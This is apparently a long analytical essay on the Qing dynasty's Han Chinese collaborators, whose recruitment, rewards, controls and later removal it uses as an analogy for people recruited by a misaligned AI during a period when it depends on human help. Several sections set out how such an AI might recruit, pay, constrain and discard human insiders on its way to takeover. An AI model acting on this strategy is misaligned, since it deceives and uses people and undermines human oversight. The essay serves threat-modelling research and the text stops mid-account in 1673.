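# How the Qing Used and Removed Its Han Chinese Allies, and What This Suggests About Humans Recruited by an AI

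## The conquest, the allies and the comparison with AI

The Qing dynasty governed China from 1644 until 1912. Its ruling house and core soldiers were Manchus, a people from the northeast, beyond the Great Wall. They took the country from the Ming, a dynasty of the Han, China's majority ethnic group. The Manchus were far too few to do this alone, so Han gunners, officers, officials and whole surrendered armies did much of the fighting and governing. The Qing court rewarded them with rank, land, marriages and, in three cases, something close to a kingdom. It also ranked most of them below Manchus, kept them under watch and, over the following century, removed some of them.

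That history bears on a question in AI safety. Some researchers worry about an AI system that has goals people would reject and that, for a while, needs human help to reach them. Such a system would have to find people who would help it willingly or without realising. Nobody has yet seen what would happen to those people once the system no longer needed them. The Qing had a very large number of helpers, and historians can follow them through its records for well over a hundred years.

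### Why the Manchus needed Han help

Nurhaci (1559–1626) united most of the Jurchen tribes and in 1616 founded a state, the Later Jin. His son Hong Taiji (1592–1643) renamed the Jurchens the Manchus in 1635 and the state the Qing in 1636. Their main institution was the Eight Banners, which Nurhaci set up in 1615. Every Manchu household belonged to one of eight banners, each with its own flag. Its men fought in the banner, the family drew its living through it, and the children inherited membership. The khan or a senior noble in effect owned each banner and the people in it (Chung 2025, *Ethnicizing Artillery Technology*).

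Nurhaci declared war on the Ming in 1618 and took the frontier town of Fushun, whose commander surrendered and entered his service. His armies kept the initiative for eight years. Then the Ming built a chain of walled cities along the Liaoxi corridor, the coastal strip that leads to the Great Wall, and mounted European-style cannon on the walls, where Manchu cavalry could not reach them. Nurhaci attacked one of these cities, Ningyuan, in 1626 and lost. Hong Taiji failed there and at Jinzhou the next year. In 1629 he bypassed the corridor by going through Mongolia and reached the walls of Beijing, but his supply line was too long for a siege. He left garrisons in four captured towns. After the Ming brought up cannon and retook one, he abandoned the other three.

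The Manchus had a formidable field army but could not break through walls. Among their subjects, Chung writes, only the Han knew how to make and fire the newest guns. Most of the Han subjects were then bondservants, whom Manchu households owned and could buy, sell or leave to their heirs. In February 1631 Hong Taiji's Han craftsmen cast their first heavy cannon, which weighed two or three tonnes, and within two weeks he had put a Han officer, Tong Yangxing, in charge of all his Han subjects.

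Besides guns, defectors brought knowledge of the roads and garrisons on the Ming side, and they could talk former colleagues into surrendering. After 1644 the Qing needed people who could govern. *Tributary Labour Relations in China During the Ming-Qing Transition* (Moll-Murata, 2016) attributes the rise of non-Manchu soldiers into senior civilian posts largely to the rulers' lack of administrative and linguistic skills. A university lecture from edX, *Manchu Identity and the Meanings of Minority Rule*, adds that the Qing could not have kept its institutions going without the cooperation of the gentry, the wealthy and educated families of the provinces.

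### How few the Manchus were

The size of the ruling group depends on who is counted. The edX lecture gives a ratio of roughly 250 Chinese to every Manchu. Moll-Murata puts the banner elite at about two per cent of the population, or one person in fifty. The banner elite is the larger group because the banners also included Mongols and Han.

Estimates of the conquering army differ more widely. Moll-Murata, drawing on the historian Mark Elliott, reports 300,000 to 500,000 adult men in the banners in 1644, excluding bondservants. About 43 per cent were Manchu (roughly 130,000 to 215,000 men), 22 per cent Mongol and 35 per cent Han (roughly 105,000 to 175,000). *The Conquest Elite of the Ch'ing Empire* (2008), a chapter of the *Cambridge History of China*, puts Manchu combatants at 110,000 to 140,000 and Han bannermen at perhaps as many as 340,000. The Manchus were the largest group in their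 own army on Elliott's figures, but Han bannermen may have outnumbered them by more than two to one on the Cambridge figures. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since the Cambridge total includes Chinese-speaking residents of the northeast who were loosely called Han bannermen.

Even by the low estimate, the Han made up about a third of the banner force, and the banners supplied only a small part of the manpower the war required. According to *A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners* (2016), the banners were vastly fewer than the Ming's supporters even with their Mongol and Han members included, and that comparison leaves out the rebel armies then roaming China.

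### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1618 | Nurhaci declares war on the Ming and takes Fushun |
| 1631 | Hong Taiji forms the first Han artillery corps |
| 1642 | He completes eight Han banners alongside the Manchu and Mongol ones |
| 1644 | Rebels take Beijing and the last Ming emperor in the capital kills himself; the Ming general Wu Sangui lets the Qing army through Shanhai Pass, and it occupies the city |
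| By about 1660 | Three Han generals hold large domains in the south |
| 1673–81 | The southern domains revolt and the Qing destroys them |
| From 1742 | The court moves many Han households out of the banners |

The intervals in the table show that these arrangements lasted long after the Qing captured Beijing. Wu Sangui opened the pass in 1644 and was still a prince in 1673. The Han banners had existed for a century before the court began to reduce them.

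### Four groups and four stages

Historians often call Ming subjects who served the Qing during the conquest collaborators, a word that need not imply blame. How collaborators fared depended heavily on their position in the Qing order, so it helps to distinguish four groups.

The early defectors came over before 1644, many of them individually and with something specific to offer. Tong Yangxing, for example, was a merchant who passed Ming intelligence to Nurhaci, went to prison for it, escaped, and married into the ruling family.

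The Hanjun, the Han divisions of the Eight Banners, grew out of the artillery corps of 1631. Hanjun soldiers and their sons had the status and privileges of bannermen. They generally ranked below Manchus, however, and *Manchus and Han*, a history of relations between the two peoples, places them below the Mongols too. It also distinguishes the Old Hanjun, descended from Han frontiersmen of southern Manchuria, from the New Hanjun, descended from captives taken in the 1644 invasion and later wars. When the court reduced the banners in the eighteenth century, most of the people it removed were New Hanjun.

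Far more Han soldiers served outside the banners than in them. The Qing gathered surrendered Ming troops into the Green Standard Army, a separate Han force without banner privileges.

The feudatory princes held territory from the Qing in return for service. Wu Sangui held Yunnan and Guizhou in the southwest, Shang Kexi held Guangdong, and the Geng family held Fujian. Together, their domains were called the Three Feudatories. An ally could hold several different positions over his career. Shang Kexi defected in the 1630s, belonged to the Hanjun, and later became a prince on the south coast.

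The Han allies' dealings with the Qing fall into four stages: the court recruited, rewarded, constrained and, in some cases, removed them. Removal covers anything from dismissal or loss of banner status to execution. The stages help sort the evidence, but events did not always follow this order. In the early 1620s Nurhaci conscripted one Han man in twenty and gave these recruits firearms. He disbanded the unit in 1625 after a series of Han revolts, although the Ming still held their forts and he clearly still had a use for gunners. His son Hong Taiji had to rebuild the force. Reward and constraint could also come together. Hong Taiji raised the standing of bondservants by freeing them to serve in the artillery, but they legally remained subjects of their Manchu banner lords until 1642.

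Han officers also helped set the terms. Chung argues that they knew what their gunnery was worth and bargained with it for twelve years, petitioning for a larger corps and higher status while Hong Taiji demanded proof of loyalty and results. Most earlier historians, in Chung's account, treated the Hanjun as something the throne designed. If Chung is right, being needed gave these men real leverage.

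### The comparison with AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, though it need not bear anyone ill will. One common explanation for misalignment is that developers train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and a capable system becomes very good at satisfying the stand-in. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs AI risks with historical cases, illustrates this with Soviet nail factories. Planners set targets by weight, and the factories met them by making a few enormous nails that nobody could use.

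An AI-recruited insider is a person with useful access or a useful position who acts for a misaligned AI, knowingly or unknowingly. This person might be a technician, a purchasing officer or a minister's adviser. The period of dependence is the time during which the AI, or a ruler, cannot achieve its goals without such people. The comparison consists of four claims, any of which could be wrong.

1. A misaligned AI would pass through a period of dependence on people. This is false if the system could do everything for itself from the beginning.
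2. It would pay the people it relied on, in money, status, information or promises. Here the Qing case may mislead. Wu Sangui knew whom he was letting through the pass. A person who does not know that he is working for an AI may need no reward beyond his ordinary wages.
3. It would limit its helpers, so that they could not easily turn on it or raise their price. Evidence against this would be a system that gave them lasting, independent power. The southern domains are an awkward case, because there the Qing did roughly that.
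4. It would drop them when it no longer needed them.

The last claim matters most to anyone thinking of helping such a system, and it is the hardest to test. Rulers also drop allies who rebel or cost too much, and a new ruler may simply want his own men. In Moll-Murata's brief account, the southern lords aspired to rule all of China, and the court then seized their fiefs. If events ran in that order, the war of 1673 is weak evidence of how rulers treat allies who have merely stopped being useful. It is much better evidence if the court moved first, against men who had been content with what they held.

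The comparison also has a mismatch that affects all four claims. The Manchus could eventually do without particular Han, such as Wu Sangui or the New Hanjun households, but they always needed the Han as a whole, who grew the food, paid the taxes and staffed the local offices. Some of the Qing's restraint towards its collaborators may reflect this dependence. A sufficiently capable AI might one day not need people at all, and it would be a mistake to expect the same restraint from it then. On the other hand, some of what emperors did to their allies came from jealous relatives, heirs to protect and personal grudges, and an AI might have no equivalent.

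### What a single case can support

No published work appears to make this comparison at length. The closest is one paragraph of *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which likens the Manchus to a powerful AI that people invite in during an emergency and later cannot remove. The paragraph mentions that Wu Sangui opened the pass but omits his later career, which is the part relevant to an AI's human allies. The essay also discusses hired soldiers who seized power from their employers, but there it compares the AI to the soldiers and humanity to the employers.

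The comparison therefore has to draw on two literatures. Historians of the Qing have studied the collaborators closely, but not in relation to AI. Writers on AI takeover have tended to ask whether an AI could win. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, for instance, examines Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument about human-level systems that spread quickly through a wide range of jobs. These writers have given less attention to what an AI would do with its human helpers after winning.

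One historical case can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is. If the Qing recruited men, honoured them for decades and then removed them once it could do so safely, then a long record of generous treatment does not guarantee that an ally is secure. Estimating a probability would require a count of rulers who rose with outside help, including those who kept faith with their helpers. The Qing is a poor sample of these rulers because it comes to mind for its removals. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, approaches AI risk through reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might serve as a starting point for a forecast, but grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, writes about the Spanish and Portuguese conquests and says that such case studies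 can be suggestive but do not prove anything about AI.

The Qing case has an advantage over most single examples because it contains several smaller ones. The same court dealt with gunners, bannermen, ordinary Han troops and princes over the same decades, and treated them differently. If an ally's safety depended on being needed, the groups that the court needed longest should also have lasted longest.

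## The documentary record of recruitment, reward and constraint, 1618–1673

Li Yongfang, the Ming commander who surrendered Fushun in 1618, received a granddaughter of Nurhaci as his wife. The marriage was a great honour, but it also tied his family to the khan's and left him little chance of going back to the Ming. Much of what the Manchus gave their Han recruits both rewarded and constrained them. A place in the banners brought a man a living and put him under a commander, and a princely title raised him above almost everyone while giving the court a reason to bring his heir to Beijing. Rewards and controls should therefore be considered together, with attention to how much each recruit could still do without the court once he had accepted its terms.

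### What the leading recruits brought and received

Li brought Nurhaci a town, its garrison and his own clan. In 1634, by Chung's account, Hong Taiji granted him six companies, the basic units of the banners. A Manchu company had a standard strength of 300 men. Some members of Li's companies were his subordinates and the rest were his Manchu wife's bondservants, so he owed part of his following to the marriage. His family also benefited, and when the Hanjun became eight banners in 1642, Bayan, a member of Li's lineage, led one of them.

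Fan Wencheng, a young scholar from the same region, also joined Nurhaci in 1618. He had no soldiers, but he understood how the Ming governed, and Hong Taiji made him a close adviser and later a grand secretary, one of the senior officials who drafted state papers. Fan belonged to a banner, held no territory, and had influence only while the ruler listened to him. Advisers like him could speak on war, taxes and appointments, but could hardly oppose Manchu privileges.

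Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming, officers of the Ming artillery corps at Dengzhou on the Shandong coast, had far more to offer. They mutinied, sacked the town and captured more than twenty European-style cannon. When Ming forces drove them out in the spring of 1633, they escaped by sea and wrote to Hong Taiji, claiming to have tens of thousands of armoured men and more than a hundred ships. The lists they submitted in June came to 3,643 soldiers and 448 sailors, or 12,151 people with their families. That was still as many soldiers as the whole Hanjun had. Hong Taiji left these men under their own commanders. In 1636 he made Kong and Geng princes, along with Shang Kexi, who had defected from the islands off Liaodong in 1634. The mutineers needed little watching at first, because they faced execution by the Ming and their families now lived on Qing soil.

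The three princes soon lost their special value as gunners. At the siege of Songshan in 1639, the Qing deployed 30 heavy cannon, of which the Hanjun manned 27 and the princes' forces only three. If Hong Taiji had wanted the princes only for their guns, he could have broken up their forces around then. In 1642 he attached their troops to the Hanjun but left the princes in command.

Hong Chengchou had commanded the Ming armies in the northeast. The Qing captured him when Songshan fell in March 1642, after a Ming deputy commander, Xia Chengde, saw no sign of relief and changed sides. Hong Taiji enrolled him in the Hanjun but gave him no important post. After 1644 the court sent him to Nanjing to bring the lower Yangzi under control, and in the 1650s it sent him to direct the war in the southwest, but he always directed other men's troops and never had a territory. He knew many of the Ming officials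 whose surrender he wanted, and his own career gave them reason to expect office.

Wu Sangui brought the Qing an army and control of Shanhai Pass, and they made him a prince in 1644. In 1653 his son Wu Yingxiong married a daughter of Hong Taiji and settled in Beijing, where he was also a hostage. From 1648 Wu Sangui served in Shaanxi alongside Li Guohan, one of the eight Hanjun banner leaders of 1642. Li died in 1658, before Wu reached Yunnan.

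Fan and Hong held offices that the court had created and could give to someone else. Kong, Geng, Shang and Wu brought soldiers who followed them personally, and none of the honours the four men received changed that.

### Liaodong under Nurhaci and Hong Taiji

Ordinary Han people had much less to bargain with. When Nurhaci conquered Liaodong, the region east of the Liao River, in the early 1620s, he invited Han people from across the river to settle there as free landowners and promised that all would be equal subjects of the khan. In some districts he ordered Jurchens and Han to live in the same households. Moll-Murata describes this as an attempt at integration that the Han resented. They rebelled, and some reports said they had poisoned the Jurchens living among them, though she treats these reports with some doubt.

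Nurhaci then abandoned equality. A document of 1624 describes the authorities sorting Han households by how much grain they owned, freeing those above a certain amount and enslaving those below it. The authorities may have reasoned that households able to feed themselves were no burden on the state, and that the rest should work for their food. The worst treatment came in 1625, when Manchu troops killed many Han people while suppressing the revolts, and Nurhaci distributed most of the survivors to Manchu households as bondservants. He was more lenient with Han who had joined him before the conquest of Liaodong. The families of Li Yongfang and Tong Yangxing, who belonged to this earlier group, kept their rank throughout these years.

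Hong Taiji reversed part of this soon after he came to power. He restored civilian status to some of the Han, settled them in farming communities under Han officials, and had them registered. In 1629 he held an examination for educated men and freed the bondservants who passed, giving their owners other bondservants in exchange. According to Moll-Murata, he changed the policy because he was a usurper and needed Chinese support. But many Han were still in bondage to Manchu households in the 1630s, and their release became Han officials' main request to him.

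Hong Taiji also tried to make the state attractive to newcomers. In 1632 Prince Yoto proposed marrying surrendered officers to Manchu women, and about a thousand such marriages followed. Hong Taiji hoped that sharing a home and meals would help these men forget the country they had left. In 1638 he told the princes to find wives for new arrivals who were too poor to marry and horses for soldiers who had none, and promised to help any banner lord who could not afford it.

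### Did better terms bring more defections?

Surrender dates are weaker evidence than one might expect that bad terms discouraged Ming officers from joining the Manchus. Chung lists the 64 officers whom Hong Taiji appointed to the Hanjun banners in 1642 and gives an exact year of surrender for 31 of them. Fifteen surrendered by 1622, none from 1623 to 1629, and sixteen between 1630 and 1642. The gap covers the worst of Nurhaci's treatment of the Han, but during most of those years the Manchus were also held up at the Liaoxi forts and captured few Ming officers. The list also omits anyone who had died or lost his post by 1642.

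The individual cases suggest that men changed sides more because they were defeated than because they were persuaded. The garrison of Dalinghe held out for 82 days in 1631, resorting to cannibalism, and surrendered when its commander knew that no relief would come. Kong and Geng were fugitives when they defected. Xia Chengde changed sides inside a starving city. In May 1642 the Qing stormed the town of Tashan and massacred its seven thousand defenders because they had not surrendered in time. Two weeks later the officers at nearby Xingshan surrendered as soon as cannon brought down part of their wall, at least as much out of fear as because of any promise of good treatment.

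Zu Dashou, the Ming commander at Dalinghe, surrendered and persuaded Hong Taiji to let him return to Jinzhou on the pretext of handing over that city too. He then defended Jinzhou against the Qing for another decade. Hong Taiji took no revenge on the relatives Zu had left behind. Several received office, and by 1638 one of them, Zu Kefa, was a senior official in the court of censors. This leniency did not persuade Zu to surrender again, which he did in April 1642 after more than a year of blockade. But it meant that he had a family in good standing to join, and that other Ming officers could see how the Qing treated the relatives of a man who had deceived it.

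### How Han officers bargained with artillery

The twelve years of bargaining that Chung describes are the best-documented case in the record of helpers using their usefulness to gain status.

The first rewards went to individual craftsmen. Wang Tianxiang, whom the Manchus had captured in their raid on northern China, was a bondservant when he helped cast the first heavy cannon in 1631. Hong Taiji freed him and made him a minor officer. Two assistants and a gunner received ten green garments each, but the sources do not record whether he freed them too. Ding Qiming, another captive from the raid, rose two ranks at once for finding a crew of smiths who could forge the guns.

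Bargaining proper began in March 1632, when Tong Yangxing sent the khan, Hong Taiji, a memorial, or formal petition. Tong had about 3,000 men and wanted more, which meant taking Han bondservants away from their Manchu owners. He argued that the state had not used Han soldiers before because it had not used gunpowder weapons. With more trained men and more heavy guns, it could take the Ming forts, so he urged Hong Taiji to conscript the Han. Chung points out that this argument leaps from gunners to Han people in general. Most Han bondservants had never fired a cannon. Tong treated being Han as a qualification, and so used the scarcity of a few specialists to make a claim on behalf of a whole population.

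Other petitions followed in 1633. Ding Wensheng and Zhao Fuxing, two advisers at the ministry of war, wrote that captured gunners lacked food and clothing and suffered abuse from their officers. They asked how such men would serve in the next war, and wanted the khan to promote the best of them and use them as instructors. Ma Guangyuan, a Ming officer who had joined the Manchus in 1630, proposed putting some 200 gunners into the Hanjun regiments and giving them farm labourers, since men who trained all year could not grow their own food. Zhu Shichang, one of the first Hanjun commanders, asked the khan to transfer all artillery supplies to the corps. Each proposal would have strengthened the army but also moved guns, skilled men or land from Manchu control to Han officers.

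Hong Taiji gave them much of what they wanted. In August 1633 he conscripted 1,580 Han men from Manchu households, one for every ten Han adults a household held. He had often compensated the owners in earlier cases, but this order mentioned no compensation. The new soldiers could ride their own horses and eat their own harvests, and their wives no longer faced bondage if widowed. The state had created only two Han companies before 1634, but it created at least 31 between 1634 and 1636. By the middle of 1634 the corps had more than thirty heavy cannon and a new official name, the Heavy Army, which the Han cannon-maker Zhu Shiyin had suggested.

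*Negotiation and Innovation* (Chung 2024) describes the people who bargained in this way as Han subjects, mostly bondservants, who were fully aware of how much the Qing needed their knowledge. The petitions support a narrower claim, that leaders with access to the khan bargained and the people below them shared in the gains. Officers and officials wrote the petitions. Tong had married into the ruling family, and Ma held one of the highest military ranks. They spoke for gunners who were often bondservants, but Chung's account of the negotiation includes no petition from a gunner.

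There is also some doubt about whether the petitions caused the reforms. No reply from Hong Taiji to the early memorials survives. Kong and Geng's offer to defect reached him a few days after Ma's petition, and the prospect of gaining their ships and cannon excited the court three months before the conscription. Frederic Wakeman, a historian of the conquest, argues instead that powerful Manchu nobles constrained Hong Taiji, so he built up the Hanjun to gain soldiers of his own. Every bondservant he moved into the corps also weakened a rival. Chung accepts that Hong Taiji gained in this way, but thinks the Han officers saw an opportunity and offered him an alliance.

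The founding of the Mongol Eight Banners in 1635 is another difficulty, because the Mongols gained full banner status seven years before the Han without any artillery to trade. Scarce skill was clearly not the only way to get that status. The rewards after Songshan, however, leave little doubt that the court valued gunners highly. Although the siege had failed, a first-class gunner received fifty taels of silver, while an ordinary Hanjun soldier received one.

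Chung's argument depends on the Han officers knowing what they had to offer and who needed it. Someone who helped an AI without knowing it could not bargain like this, however much the AI needed their help.

### What the court demanded in return

Hong Taiji soon began to push back. In February 1634, when a group of Han settlement captains complained that their labour service was too heavy, he answered that the state conscripted one Han man in ten but one Manchu in three. Some Han settlements held a thousand men, he said, while a Manchu official of the highest merit received a hundred. He told them that the Han owed their banner, horses and quick promotions to his grace, and that he had been more generous to them than to his own people. When he asked the Han officials to respond, they apologised, thanked him, and agreed that their ranks exceeded what they had earned in battle. Chung sees this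 as a turning point, after which privileges the officers had won by being useful counted as gifts, for which they owed gratitude and proof of loyalty.

Hanjun, Manchu and Mongol troops all looted during the Korean campaign of 1636–37, and four Hanjun officers hung back during the landing on Kado Island while others died ahead of them. A court tried men from all three groups. It convicted seven Hanjun officers and sentenced five of them to death. Hong Taiji commuted the death sentences but took away the men's posts and property. He publicly compared the Han officials unfavourably with hunting dogs. The next day one of them, Bao Chengxian, proposed dividing the Hanjun corps and putting a Manchu supervisor over it. Hong Taiji divided it into two banners but appointed no supervisor. Chung suggests that a Manchu noble in charge of nearly 10,000 extra men would have worried him more than Han commanders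 who had no other base of power.

The accusations became more serious in 1638, when Hong Taiji accused Zhu Shichang of being present in body while his heart remained with the Ming. Zhu had asked for a ban on selling captured Han women into prostitution, and Hong Taiji replied that Manchu soldiers had earned their captives. Zhu's own Han colleagues tried him and recommended death, but Hong Taiji exiled him instead. Zhu's disgrace also led to the exile of his brother Zhu Shiyin, who had supervised the casting of the first heavy cannon and whose technical skill had once brought the family honours.

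After the failure at Songshan, the court turned the same suspicion on the Hanjun commanders. It accused them of misreporting their ammunition, supplying bad cannonballs and building poor roads, all to spare their fellow Han inside the city. Chung thinks inexperience explains the failure better. The Qing had never tried a siege on this scale, and its ammunition ran low within days. The infantry also attacked a day late, after the Manchu prince Daišan advised Hong Taiji to wait, and the delay gave the defenders a night to recover. The court sentenced Ma Guangyuan to death but allowed him to pay to escape execution, and Hong Taiji again softened the penalty. He then split the corps into four banners.

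In July 1642, two months after Hanjun guns had broken the walls of Tashan and Xingshan, Hong Taiji made the final division of the Hanjun, into eight banners. Han bannermen no longer belonged legally to Manchu banner lords, a change they had wanted for a decade. The division also spread command among eight men, whereas in 1637 Shi Tingzhu and Ma Guangyuan had led the whole force. Seven of the eight had joined the Manchus before 1630. Three officers who had surrendered in the latest fighting received only reserve appointments. Hong Taiji was raising the standing of the corps while preventing any single commander from gaining power with it, and he kept the newest arrivals on something like probation.

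He could do this partly because the skill had become less rare. Of the 28 officers leading the Hanjun in 1641, at least 19 directed or fired cannon in the campaigns that followed, many for the first time. Individual gunners were therefore easier to replace, although the corps as a whole was more valuable than ever.

### How firm was the line between Han and Manchu?

Whether a Han recruit could ever become a full insider depends partly on what "Han" meant, and historians disagree about this. Pamela Crossley argues that the throne largely created the division of the population into Manchus, Mongols and Han. In Chung's summary, she holds that Hong Taiji's classification of 1635 was a political and social innovation, and that a Manchu ethnic identity became firmly established only after the Taiping Rebellion of the mid-nineteenth century. Crossley describes the early Han subjects, whom the Manchus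 called Nikan, as people who lived in towns or farming villages to the west and spoke mainly Chinese. A category based on way of life could include people with Jurchen or Korean ancestors.

Mark Elliott thinks that ethnic boundaries already mattered in Hong Taiji's time. He understands ethnicity as a claim to difference, based on culture or descent, that can change with a group's needs. On this view, the throne made political use of distinctions that people already recognised, rather than inventing them. Elliott cites the Han bannermen, who acquired a new ethnic standing by living within the banner system, although their ancestry gave them no right to it.

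The lives of the recruits offer support for both historians. Tong Yangxing's kin later claimed Manchu descent and petitioned the Kangxi emperor to move them into the Manchu banners. Historians still argue over whether the claim was true, but the fact that a leading Hanjun family could make it suggests that the line between Han and Manchu was movable, at least for people with influence. The trials of 1638 and 1639 suggest the opposite. Zhu Shichang had served for seventeen years when Hong Taiji accused him of a secret attachment to the Ming on the basis of his concern for other Han people. Chung agrees with Elliott that ethnicity was a real force before 1644, but considers it one distinction among several. The release of bondservants in 1633, for example, was as much a change in their class as a policy towards the Han.

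The disagreement matters for the recruits because, if the throne made the categories, it could promote a loyal family out of the suspect one or push others back into it. If the categories rested on what Manchu soldiers and nobles already believed, even a friendly emperor had limited power to change a family's standing. The record contains both kinds of case, and prominent families could change category more easily than ordinary soldiers.

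### Holding a Han army after 1644

Hong Taiji had worried about 10,000 Han soldiers, but after the occupation of Beijing his successors took over entire Ming armies. They needed these armies to fight the war but could not fit them into the banners.

The Qing put most former Ming troops into the Green Standard Army, often under Hanjun officers. These officers spoke the soldiers' language and understood Ming military habits, whereas direct command by Manchus tended to provoke resistance or further desertions. They had also spent years or decades under Manchu rule, and their rank, pay and family registration were all in the banners. A Hanjun general who rebelled with his Chinese troops would therefore lose his family's place as well as his own. The court also took former Ming officers into the Hanjun and sent them back to command the men they had led before. This kept units working but preserved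 the personal ties that made them dangerous.

The Green Standard troops soon outnumbered the banner garrisons, and the court reduced the risk of revolt by scattering them across many small posts, where they guarded roads, granaries and river crossings, chased bandits and escorted prisoners. Provincial governors, governors-general and military commanders each controlled some of the troops, and none controlled all the forces in a province. A commander who wanted to revolt would have had to gather his men from dozens of places, and other officials would have noticed. Scattering the troops also made them slow to assemble against an invader or a large rebellion.

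The court, by contrast, concentrated the banner troops in Beijing and in garrisons in most provincial capitals. By Moll-Murata's figures, about half of the active bannermen in the early eighteenth century were in Beijing, a fifth in Manchuria, and the remaining three-tenths in the garrisons of China proper and the frontiers. A small garrison could not hold a province by itself, but it could protect the governor's seat, watch the local Chinese troops and survive until help arrived.

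Garrison life also made bannermen dependent on the treasury. Before the conquest they had lived by farming, hunting and plunder between campaigns. In the garrisons they received monthly silver and a grain allowance, and many sold the land that the court had given them. The payments supported Hanjun and Manchu families in the same way. A Han bannerman had more security than a Green Standard soldier, but he had fewer other ways to make a living if the court removed him from the banners.

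The Qing court had a hold on the most powerful men because it kept their sons in Beijing. A prince's son there received a title, a household and often a Manchu bride, and learned to think of the imperial family as his own. He was also within reach if his father rebelled. This deterred the father only while he cared more about his son than about what he might gain. The arrangement was also hard to sustain, because the best hostage was the heir, whom the family needed at home when the prince grew old or died.

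### Where the controls were weakest

In the south the court gave up most of these methods. Wu Sangui, Shang Kexi and the Geng family kept armies they had brought with them or built up themselves, and stationed them in their own domains. Guangzhou and Fuzhou had no permanent banner garrisons to balance Shang and Geng; the court created them only after the princes had gone. Wu commanded the troops in Yunnan and Guizhou and also influenced civil appointments there, so the officials who should have reported on him often owed him their positions. The domains were also very expensive, which later became part of the case against them.

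The court allowed this because it did not have the soldiers to replace Wu, Shang and the Gengs. Ming loyalists were still fighting in the far south long after Beijing fell, and the last claimant to the Ming throne held out in the southwest until Wu pursued him into Burma and had him killed in 1662. On the southeast coast, the Zheng family's fleet raided the mainland and later operated from Taiwan. Manchu cavalry fought best on open ground in the north and fared badly in mountains, rice fields and southern heat. Banner troops were already stretched thin between the capital and the garrisons, while the three lords had experienced Han armies that could fight in the south and stay there afterwards.

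Habit probably played a part too. Since 1633 the Qing had allowed commanders who arrived with armies to keep them, and the policy had worked for decades. Kong Youde died fighting for the dynasty in 1652. Shang and the Gengs took and held the southern coast. To the court, a prince with his own troops must have seemed expensive but reliable, and it had little reason to start a quarrel while it was still fighting Ming loyalists.

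That reason faded after 1662, and the court's main hold on the princes, the sons they kept in Beijing as hostages, was weakening at the same time. Geng Jingzhong had lived at court as a young man and married into the imperial clan. By 1671 he was ruling Fujian in his own right. Shang Kexi's eldest son, Shang Zhixin, had also served in Beijing, and returned to Guangdong that year to help his ageing father. Both families still had younger sons in the capital, and Wu Yingxiong was there with his Manchu wife. But former hostages now commanded two of the three southern armies, or soon would.

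## The removal of the three southern princes, 1673–1681

The Kangxi emperor came to the throne as a small boy in 1661 and took power from his regents in 1669. In 1671 the court accepted Geng Jingzhong's succession in Fujian and allowed the ailing Shang Kexi to hand his military duties in Guangdong to his son Shang Zhixin. The princes could reasonably assume that their domains had become hereditary.

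### What the princes held

*Bruchstücke aus der Geschichte Chinas unter der Mandschu-Dynastie* (Haenisch, 1913) translates an account of the war that the scholar Wei Yuan wrote in the 1840s and checks it against court documents. According to Wei Yuan, the governors of Yunnan and Guizhou answered to Wu Sangui, the ministries in Beijing could not interfere with his appointments, and the finance ministry could not delay his funds. Men he had chosen held posts all over the empire. He ran salt wells, mines and mints, collected tolls at passes and markets, and secretly stored saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder. He bought several thousand horses a year through Tibet, so he did not rely on the war ministry for mounts.

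Wu also seems to have tried to make himself needed. He reported Mongol raids on his northern border that had never happened, then reported that he had driven the raiders off. Wei Yuan thought he did this to look important. As a Qing subject writing about a condemned rebel, Wei Yuan had no reason to be generous, but his explanation is plausible because Wu's last real enemy in the region was dead.

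Shang and Geng each had 6,000 to 7,000 regular Han troops and 20,000 recruits. Wu had 12,000 veterans and several tens of thousands of recruits. By these figures, the three armies had roughly 100,000 men in total.

The cost of the domains is less certain. Popular accounts often say that Wu's troops took a third of the government's revenue and that the three princes took half the treasury. According to Wei Yuan, ministers told the throne in 1660 that salaries and military pay in Yunnan came to more than nine million taels a year (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver). He writes that the total later passed twenty million with Fujian and Guangdong included, and that an audit showed half the treasury had gone to the princes.

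These figures are inconsistent. If nine million was a third of revenue, the government took in about 27 million a year, but if twenty million was half the treasury, it had 40 million to spend. The fractions probably measure different things in different years. The nine million covers a whole province in wartime, when Manchu troops were still stationed there, so it overstates what Wu's own army cost. "Half the treasury" refers to government spending, which can exceed income while reserves last. Although neither figure is a budget for 1673, both support the view that the domains were a very heavy expense for the rest of the country, especially the rich lower Yangzi provinces that made up the shortfall.

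The princes also kept money that never reached Beijing. *Rebellion of the Three Feudatories* (Larson, 2022) lists monopolies in salt, gold, copper and ginseng, and puts their private income at the equivalent of about ten million ounces of silver a year.

In 1660 the court's ministers proposed saving money by dismissing 20,000 of the 50,000 Green Standard soldiers in Yunnan. Wu replied that the border was too unsettled, and he afterwards expanded his standing army with the troops from his campaigns in Burma and against a native ruler in Guizhou.

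### The requests to retire

In the spring of 1673 Shang Kexi asked to retire to Liaodong and leave Guangdong to his son, Shang Zhixin. According to Wei Yuan, he asked because he no longer knew what to do about his son, who drank, behaved cruelly and had taken over the running of the province, and not because he was testing anyone. A friend had advised him to request retirement in the hope of seeing the emperor and explaining himself.

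Shang asked for his domain to pass to a successor. The ministry instead recommended breaking up his army and sending the men home, and the court abolished the domain.

Alarmed, Wu and Geng both tested the emperor's intentions that summer by asking to withdraw their own troops. Wu had made a similar offer in 1667, citing an eye complaint, but had remained in Yunnan with his soldiers still on the payroll. *Three Impeachments*, a history of Kangxi's court, dates the decisive offer to 1671 in its introduction, but the court documents that Haenisch cites place it in the seventh month of 1673.

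Most of Kangxi's senior officials wanted to refuse the resignations. They argued that the native peoples of Yunnan and Guizhou were restless, and that if Wu left, the court would have to replace him with Manchu troops, which would be expensive and might itself cause disturbances. It was therefore not clear that removing the princes would save money. The ministers of finance, war and justice, Misgan, Mingju and Moro, pressed hard for accepting the resignations. Kangxi referred the question to a council of princes and high officials, which also failed to agree. He then decided to remove the three southern princes and ordered them to resettle beyond Shanhai Pass, in the Manchu homeland.

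Historians disagree about how far the decision was Kangxi's own. According to *Three Impeachments*, his biographer Jonathan Spence attributes it mainly to the emperor, while H. Lyman Miller and Silas Wu think his grandmother must have played a part. Kangxi visited her almost daily, including just before and just after he decided.

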